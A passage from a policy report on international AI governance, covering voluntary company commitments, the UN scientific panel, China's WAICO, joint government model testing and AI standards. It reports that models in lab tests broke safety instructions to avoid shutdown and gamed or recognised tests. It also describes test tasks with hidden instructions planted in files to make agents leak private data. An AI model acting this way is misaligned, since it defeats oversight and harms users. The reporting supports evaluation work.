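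The OECD still runs the reporting, and companies continued to file after Évian, but the omission removes one of the few incentives to take part. A company gets less credit for answering 39 questions if the heads of government who asked for the answers do not mention them.

### Do voluntary texts change what companies do?

Defenders of voluntary commitments can point to the growing number of safety frameworks. When the Seoul commitments came out, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, an online commentary, noted that people generally thought of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the companies with safety plans. METR's list later included nine more companies. The Seoul commitments probably contributed to this increase, since they asked named companies for a specific document by a specific date. How much they contributed is uncertain, because some companies might have published anyway or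 might have been preparing for the EU's AI Act, whose guidance METR also covers in its comparison.

Bogen and colleagues found that reporting under the Hiroshima process can also benefit companies internally. It may encourage less experienced organisations to strengthen their risk management, and it gives separate teams in larger organisations a reason to coordinate. The OECD's analysis of the first reports, described in EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, found increasingly sophisticated methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This finding depends on what the companies chose to report about themselves.

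Critics reply that all of this is paperwork. The commentary on Seoul called the commitments close to the best possible, but said people paid "almost no attention" to what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies were following them. A company loses little by ignoring a framework that nobody reads closely.

Voluntary texts seem to influence companies mainly when compliance requires little sacrifice and is easy to see. Twelve companies published frameworks, which took some staff time and earned them some goodwill. Keeping a promise to stop work on a valuable model could cost a company billions of dollars, and the clearest evidence so far on whether companies will do so is that Anthropic retreated from its own version of the promise. The commitments still have some value, because a published threshold gives employees, journalists and legislators something definite to hold a company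 to. But they are weakest when a model is both very dangerous and very profitable, which is the situation the companies wrote them for.

Governments have behaved similarly. They held another summit, as promised, and set up the Network, which gave their scientists continuing work to do together. They did not set the shared thresholds, which would have required them to agree on when a model was too dangerous and then explain to their own companies why it had to be delayed.

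## United Nations forums and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Most governments had no part in the first two AI summits, but the United Nations (UN) can bring all of them together. In August 2025, its General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. Neither body can make rules, and a government can ignore the panel's reports and the Dialogue's meetings without breaking any obligation. China has promoted a separate organisation in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has a founding treaty and 38 founding members.

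### The scientific panel

In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, a set of political commitments on technology, UN members promised to create the panel, according to the Indian news site Onmanorama (2026). Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and the selection covered 140 countries, according to Tanner and colleagues. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and no other country has more than one. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel has a three-year remit.

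The job of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is to document where scientists agree and disagree about AI, while staying "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The panel (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

The preliminary report covers topics from farming to child safety, but its findings on control are the most relevant to frontier models. The panel found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems and no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. It also found growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, models trying to avoid being shut down have violated safety instructions. Leading models are also getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results. This weakens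 the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul, which rely on such tests.

The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act. Its own report illustrates the problem. The report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI could complete doubled every four to seven months, but by November METR estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months for its own tasks. The panel plans to publish shorter briefs between its annual reports, starting with the environment, child safety and how well existing governance instruments work.

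The co-chairs deliberately made no recommendations with these findings, arguing that recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. This is a reasonable concern for a group with members from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel. If the panel called for governments to license large training runs, for example, a government that opposed licensing would have a motive to dispute the science too. The drawback is that a government can accept every finding and still do nothing. The co-chairs have, however, taken a position on the urgency. Ressa said at the launch that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high.

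The panel's independence is also disputed. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called it "fully independent" when he introduced the report, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). A week later, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors argued in Tech Policy Press that the report does not establish the panel's full independence.

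The panel's main assurances are that its members serve in a personal capacity and had full discretion over the content. These assurances cover instructions to members, but not every form of outside influence. A member's employer may have an interest in the findings, and the panel has donors and a secretariat. People from Mila, the AI institute that Bengio founded, also contributed to the report. None of this shows that anyone distorted the findings. The report's content suggests that AI companies, at least, did not control it, because the panel criticises the concentration of AI in a few firms and says that nobody can guarantee the safety of their products.

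### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was the first international AI forum in which all 193 UN member states sat alongside companies, academics and civil society. The sessions covered AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. At the opening, Guterres called for a global system of AI governance, guaranteed access for developing countries and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030.

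The six months of consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to give first place to capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use AI. Most of the other groups ranked safety first. The submissions were voluntary, so the rankings are not a survey of world opinion, but they help explain why the UN is unlikely to produce safety rules soon, since most of the governments that would have to vote for them want capacity-building first.

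The two priorities overlap to some extent. A regulator cannot enforce a safety rule without engineers who can test models, and the panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Capacity-building money could pay for those engineers, but if it all went to cheap computing and chatbots for schools, the regulator would be no better able to test models.

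Tanner and colleagues summarised a private discussion on 23 July that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, helped host. Some participants thought the Dialogue in Geneva had given developing countries their first real opportunity to shape global AI governance. Others found it abstract and saw no clear path forward. One suggested that the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions rather than write new frameworks.

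The Dialogue's second session, the last under its current mandate, will take place in New York in May 2027, at the same time as a review of the Global Digital Compact. Unless the General Assembly extends the mandate, the panel will continue to issue reports after the forum meant to discuss them has ended.

Frontier companies take part in UN work, but mainly on access. In July the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission. Its members, about 44 in all, include the presidents or prime ministers of several countries and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

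### What the WAICO agreement sets up

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). On 16 July 2026, 29 states including China signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, with Guterres in attendance. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026).

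The agreement creates two main organs, a Council of the members that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. The Council can set up working groups and admit other states and international organisations as observers. Membership is open to any state, whereas China could join the Council of Europe's convention only by invitation.

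WAICO has three priorities:

- **Capacity-building.** Members will exchange policies, train people, do joint research and widen access to AI technology and services, especially for developing countries.
- **Matching supply with demand.** WAICO will connect countries that want AI applications with those that can supply them, and encourage joint work on open-source software.
- **Supporting the UN.** WAICO will help to carry out the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals.

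Eight more states signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization on 30 and 31 July, according to 央视新闻's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). SESEC's list of the first 37 signatories includes Russia under Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
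| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Sudan, Togo, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

No G7 or EU member is on the list, and neither is India, which hosted the New Delhi summit five months earlier.

### Is WAICO in force, and does it require anything on safety?

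President Xi Jinping announced the creation of WAICO in July, but its founding agreement still had to be ratified. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first state to do so, that the organisation was still being set up, and that it had 38 founding members, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Neither announcement gives the number of ratifications needed for entry into force, but with only one among 38 states, the agreement was almost certainly not in force in early November.

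Official and expert accounts of the agreement present safety as an aim. The foreign ministry describes a wish to guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and SESEC lists the mitigation of risks among WAICO's goals. Neither account mentions a duty to test models, restrict developers or report incidents, and none of the three priorities concerns these things. Short summaries can omit minor clauses, but they would probably have included a duty to report AI accidents to an organisation in Shanghai, because it would have been the most striking part of the treaty and China would have had good reason to publicise it.

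WAICO could still take up safety later. In 2025 a Chinese foreign ministry official, Ma Zhaoxu, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. By November 2026 the ministry was emphasising practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries. WAICO is also committed to respecting national sovereignty, so its Secretariat seems very unlikely to inspect a member's laboratories.

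WAICO's influence may come more through technology than through rules. SESEC asks whether its open structure will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese-led standards in practice. If a ministry trained its engineers on Chinese open-weight models through WAICO, then found a Chinese supplier through the matching service, it would probably also adopt the testing methods and documentation that came with the product, even if no treaty required it.

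### What the main players want

The United States opposes global governance of AI, mainly arguing that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. Its representatives made this argument at the Geneva Dialogue, according to Reuters reporting in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The delegation was fairly junior. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. In November, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

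The American position has some merit. A global rule on frontier models would mostly affect American companies, while the United States would have one vote among 193, and the UN cannot check whether Chinese laboratories comply. The position is weaker as an answer to the panel's findings, because faster progress does not by itself make AI agents controllable.

The United States still cooperates internationally but prefers to choose its partners. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories after a June 2026 summit in Washington. At the same summit, 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

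China argues that AI governance is fragmented, lags far behind the technology and leaves developing countries badly under-represented. 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, presents WAICO as the answer. Chinese officials also describe their low-cost open models as a public good. The complaint about representation is fair, because the G7 process excludes most of the world and few developing countries helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention.

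WAICO's members would not be on an equal footing, though, because China proposed it, hosts it and is the only member with leading frontier developers. Participants in the Brookings discussion saw it as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. They also described its African membership as small, which seems doubtful given that 13 of the first 37 signatories are African.

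The EU wants a credible, independent scientific baseline, and warned in Geneva against a race to the bottom. It already has binding rules in the AI Act, so it needs UN rules less than others do. An agreed account of the risks would help it defend the Act to trading partners who call it excessive. The EU therefore has good reason to support the scientific panel, but it has also joined Pax Silica.

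For developing countries, the main issue is access. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" that the AI race is leaving behind. That message appeals to governments whose schools and hospitals could use the technology now and whose companies will not train frontier models soon. These governments also have a reason to ask for more than access, because the panel found that most UN members depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit, and that AI tools bring much less benefit without skills, data and institutions.

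These governments can work with both China and the United States. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement and joined Pax Silica within a few weeks. A country that joins both can seek training from China and chips from the United States, but it still has little say over how companies in either country build their most capable models. The Brookings participants doubted that the UN would achieve much on that until the two countries cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

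## Joint model testing by government institutes

Nine countries and the EU have shared expertise in testing AI models since November 2024 through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most take part through an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Their joint exercises have mainly focused on testing methods. Individual institutes test unreleased models under separate agreements with developers.

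### What the Network can and cannot do

The Network first met in San Francisco as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, members dropped the word "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the United Kingdom also became coordinator. The announcement presents better testing as a way to build public trust in AI and so speed up its adoption.

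The United States describes its aims more sharply. Its institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), participates in the network to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). China is not a member, and that wording makes an invitation seem unlikely.

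The Network cannot require developers to provide a model, have it tested or delay a release, and no treaty obliges its members to act on what they find.

### The 2024 pilot

The first joint exercise was a trial run in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that some of these benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart. This did not matter much, because the institutes mainly wanted to learn what happens when several teams run the same test.

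All three teams tested the model on a set of school mathematics problems, showing it eight worked examples and having it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but Singapore's score was 6.5 percentage points lower. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. A model can solve a problem correctly but lose the mark if the software picks out the wrong number or the model runs out of space before it gives the answer. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent.

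| Institute | Mathematics score (%) | Reading score (%) | How it prompted the model on the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

The reading test included questions that the text did not answer, to see whether the model would make up answers. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts, and the American institute spent extra time refining its own. The scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. There was no error to correct this time, since all three scores were sound measurements of the same model under different conditions.

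Both results matter for any rule that rests on a test score. If a law required extra safeguards for every model that scored at least 90 percent on this test, Llama would have been exempt by a tenth of a percentage point on Singapore's first run but well above the threshold on the British and American runs. No government is likely to regulate skill at school arithmetic, but a threshold for skill at hacking or virology would have the same problem. The three institutes found the cause because they shared their logs and had nothing to gain from a particular answer. A developer that tests its own model has less reason to keep looking for bugs once the score is on the side of the threshold it prefers.

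The reading result is harder for legislators to deal with, because they would have to decide how hard testers should try to get a good score from the model. When testing for a dangerous ability, they should probably use the highest score a skilled tester can get, since a determined criminal will refine prompts too. For everyday reliability, a score from plain prompts may better reflect what users will see. A law that names only a benchmark and a number leaves this choice to whoever runs the test, and in the pilot the choice changed the score by more than nine points.

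The American team also tested the model in fourteen languages. It did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but all the worked examples were in English, which may have contributed to the gap.

### Testing in ten languages

The second exercise, in early 2025, examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards).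 Another model graded the answers, and human annotators checked the grades.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions. The findings are only indicative, because most come from a single run and few people checked each language. The report names the two models but does not say which results belong to which model, so a government could not use it to judge either of them.

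### Testing agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in nine languages, in which two models acted as agents and two others judged what the agents did. Each agent had a set of simulated tools and 156 tasks per language, involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information.

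Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others the user's request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. In a third group, the user had overlooked a risk, such as a password in one of the tweets they asked the agent to post from a file.

The better agent passed 46 percent of its tasks on average and the other passed 23 percent. Both rates were far below those in the earlier exercise, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable. An agent failed a task if it acted harmfully, refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks broke down during execution.

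Agents could also appear safe because they were incompetent. One agent had a higher pass rate in Farsi than in English on the tasks about sensitive information. The Canadian institute, which analysed the Farsi results, concluded that the agent was worse at carrying out malicious instructions in Farsi. It expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

The automated judges were not reliable enough to replace people. They disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one task, the user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

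The British institute led a separate set of cybersecurity tests, in which two openly available models tried to solve hacking puzzles. Doubling the amount of text the models could process on each task produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the tests were a bigger concern. One puzzle's instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Signs of technical faults, such as missing files or broken connections, appeared in 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's. Seah and colleagues warn that such faults may have led the institutes to underestimate what the models could do.

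The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the cybersecurity tests used software that its institute had written.

### Who runs the tests

Members contribute to these exercises in different ways. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., November 2026) examines what each institute did in each of the three exercises. It codes 29 records, one for every member in every exercise except the United States in the third. The institutes that led an exercise always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU ran some tests of their own. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises.

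Kenya's role grew over the exercises. In the second, its staff graded and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and in the third they also wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing. Singapore then ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools. Kiswahili was among the languages in which the automated judges were least reliable, and the Kenyan staff, who were best able to notice the mistakes, had little control over the scoring system.

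Adan and colleagues do not say that anyone shut Kenya out, because the documents do not show whether it chose its role. Canada was in a similar position, which suggests that money does not fully explain Kenya's role. A government that has only graded other people's test runs may find it hard to check a developer's claims on its own. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

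The study found no published exercise later than July 2025, so the Network has not published a joint test of any model released in 2026. None of its three exercises tested a frontier model before release.

### The July 2026 guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has turned some of these lessons into advice. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for third-party evaluators (organisations that test models they did not build) and covers tests that software grades.

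Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure. They then choose benchmarks that measure it, checking that the questions are not too easy and that the answers are unlikely to be in the model's training data.

The next step is elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model performs at the level the evaluator wants to measure. Adjusting prompts on the same questions used for the final score inflates that score, so the guidance recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. As a rule of thumb, evaluators explore with two to five questions, tune on 70 to 80 percent, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 percent unseen until the final run.

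Evaluators should also record the model version, the company hosting it, the settings, and the options they tried and rejected. They should keep complete logs, start with small runs to catch bugs, and compare their results with the developer's published scores in case their copy is badly configured. People should check a sample of the automated grades. If the institutes had worked this way in 2024, they would probably have found the cause of the gap in mathematics scores sooner.

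The guidance also covers models that cheat or recognise a test. A model might find a solution file left in the test environment, or behave differently because the questions look artificial. The guidance recommends that evaluators read transcripts for signs of both. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the guidance describes measuring this as an open line of research.

The guidance omits much of what matters for severe risk. It does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, or uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a person do something, such as make a weapon. It also does not explain how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow every step and still not know which score should cause alarm. The guidance is voluntary, and the Network is not a formal standards body.

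The members plan to work on agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an article by Britain's AI Security Institute. The US institute is working separately on uplift, and its draft guidance is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST.

### Access to unreleased models

The most consequential government testing happens outside the Network. In August 2024 the US institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the institute later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The institute was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now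 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Under these agreements, government testers can examine a model before its public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. This helps because testers learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses every question about them, and someone who stole the model could remove the refusals. Staff from other agencies can join, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. NIST's announcement does not mention access to model weights, training data or records of how a company uses a model internally.

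Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models that companies choose to share before release. The US government had asked American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share theirs, but it reversed that decision in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters summary of a Telegraph report. British testing of American models therefore depends on the companies' willingness to share them and, in practice, on the US government not objecting. This is awkward for the Network because the institute, which coordinates it, was for a time at risk of losing early access to many of the world's most capable models at another member's request.

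The American institute had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its reports on how AI systems performed, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money.

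### If a model does badly

The tests have no official pass mark. If the US institute finds that an unreleased model can break into well-defended computer networks, it can tell the developer and warn other parts of the government. The developer then decides whether to fix the problem, release the model anyway or hold it back. NIST describes the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to delay or block a release. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said of such models in 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

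A company may be more willing to hand over a model without safeguards if the test results cannot be used to punish it, and a private warning is enough for the many problems that are cheap to fix. Like the Seoul commitments, this arrangement is weakest when a model's only real fix is a long and costly delay.

Outsiders also cannot tell what the US government would count as a bad result. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*) but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

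Companies are now adding private auditors. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 and agreed in December on dates for carrying it out. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when each company also aims to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

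## Technical standards and how they gain legal force

The Network can only advise evaluators, but formal standards bodies write documents that a law or contract can later make binding. The main international committee for AI is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. The United States and China are members. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, but these are so late that the EU has postponed some of the Act's main duties.

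### From proposal to publication

Countries, not companies, vote in SC 42, each through its national standards body, which sends experts from industry, universities and government. The committee's parent created it at a 2017 meeting in Vladivostok, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024). An early SC 42 membership list names 22 participating members, including the United States, China, Russia and India, and 14 observers. By 2022 the committee had 52 national bodies, according to ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022). ANSI, the American member, runs the secretariat.

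Suppose a member proposes a standard for the data that an AI incident report should contain, the subject of the current draft ISO/IEC 25870. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' shared rulebook, the proposal needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote. In a committee of this size, at least five of them must also promise to contribute experts. A working group then drafts the standard and revises it in response to members' comments until the committee reaches consensus. No important group should still be firmly opposed on a substantial point, but agreement need not be unanimous.

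The draft then goes to national bodies for a twelve-week vote. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the text then undergoes technical changes, a final eight-week vote follows. The whole process usually takes about three years.

Under these rules, neither the United States nor China can pass or block a standard alone, although either can slow one down by sustaining an objection. Both can take part without committing to follow the standard, because it is voluntary. Other organisations contribute without a vote, and ISO lists the European Commission, the OECD, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and Consumers International among them.

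### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work on AI.

A company that adopts the standard decides which of its activities the management system will cover. It writes an AI policy, puts named people in charge, and assesses both the risks of its AI systems and their effects on individuals and society. It then chooses controls to reduce the risks, and must justify omitting any control on the standard's list. It keeps records, audits itself, has senior managers review the results, and corrects any problems. A certification firm can check that the company meets the standard and issue a certificate. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those firms.

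Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not establish whether a particular model is dangerous. If a certified developer trained a model that could break into a power company's network, an auditor would check that the developer had a procedure for assessing such risks, followed it and recorded the decision. But the standard does not specify a hacking test or a score above which the developer must stop, so the developer could judge the risk acceptable, release the model and keep its certificate. Certificates also usually last three years, with periodic checks, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time.

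An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still has some value, because a company with no records and nobody in charge would probably handle a dangerous model badly. But the EU decided that the standard was not enough even for ordinary high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so the Commission requested a new one.

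### Do any standards address frontier risks?

SC 42 had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists the major ones. No title on the list refers to frontier models, dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The closest are drafts on addressing risks in generative AI (ISO/IEC TS 25568), testing AI (the ISO/IEC 42119 series) and functional safety (the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series). The generative AI draft is guidance, so it will recommend measures rather than set requirements that an auditor could enforce.

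The European list has a similar gap, with no title on whether a model could help someone make a weapon. CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee, JTC 21, had published 18 documents and was developing 35. Europe now has a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The committee's main drafts cover risk management, logging, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. They support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the Act identifies by their use, such as hiring or policing, rather than by the capability of the underlying model.

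A frontier developer could apply the general documents to its work and use the cybersecurity standards to help protect its model weights. But to test for severe risks, it has to rely on company safety frameworks, its own research and informal advice such as the Network's.

### Three ways a voluntary standard becomes binding

The EU has the most systematic method. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard supporting a particular law. Once they publish it, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard remains voluntary, but a company that follows it then gains a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must treat it as complying with the law unless they can prove otherwise. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to demonstrate its compliance some other way.

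The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, as the European Commission states in its 2025 request for AI standards. For example, a company selling recruitment software could follow the standard on quality management and still have to show separately that its training data met the legal requirements.

Trade law gives standards a weaker kind of force. Under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments must base mandatory technical rules for products on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for their aims. If a rule follows the standard and has a legitimate aim such as safety, other members must presume that it does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The agreement influences how governments regulate, but it does not oblige any of them to regulate AI. It covers goods and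 not services, so it may not apply to a model that customers use over the internet.

The exception for inappropriate standards gives governments wide discretion. If the EU faced a complaint that it should have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 instead of its own quality management standard, it could invoke the exception because the two standards have different purposes. The EU does prefer international standards where they fit, and the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO lets it adopt them in full.

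Contracts are the simplest way to give a standard legal force. A hospital buying diagnostic software can make an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate a condition of the tender. If the contract also requires the supplier to keep following the standard, the hospital can sue when the supplier stops. Public purchasing can spread a standard well beyond the country where it was written. The British standards body, BSI, has already published the EU's new quality management standard as a British one, although the AI Act is not law in the United Kingdom. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) presents the standard as useful to any organisation. Requiring ISO/IEC 42001 in a contract secures only what the standard contains, so the contract has the same gap as the certificate.

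### The AI Act's missing standards

The AI Act depends heavily on standards because its own requirements are general. For example, it requires "appropriate" accuracy from a high-risk system but gives no figure. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. They missed two deadlines, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025).

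| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates the request |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
| October 2025 | They adopt emergency measures to speed up the work |
| 12 July 2026 | They adopt the first standard, EN 18286 |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus, which postpones the high-risk duties, enters into force |
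| 14 October 2026 | The Official Journal lists EN 18286 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Under the emergency measures, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The working groups would then comment on them. If the public consultation on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. In late October, only EN 18286 was finished and listed.

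EN 18286 covers quality management, including governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life. It gives companies a clearer way to meet the quality management duties in Article 17 of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in saying "This standard changes everything," because it is another standard about how a company organises its work, and the Article 17 duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the listing to 14 October 2026, when the presumption of conformity took effect.

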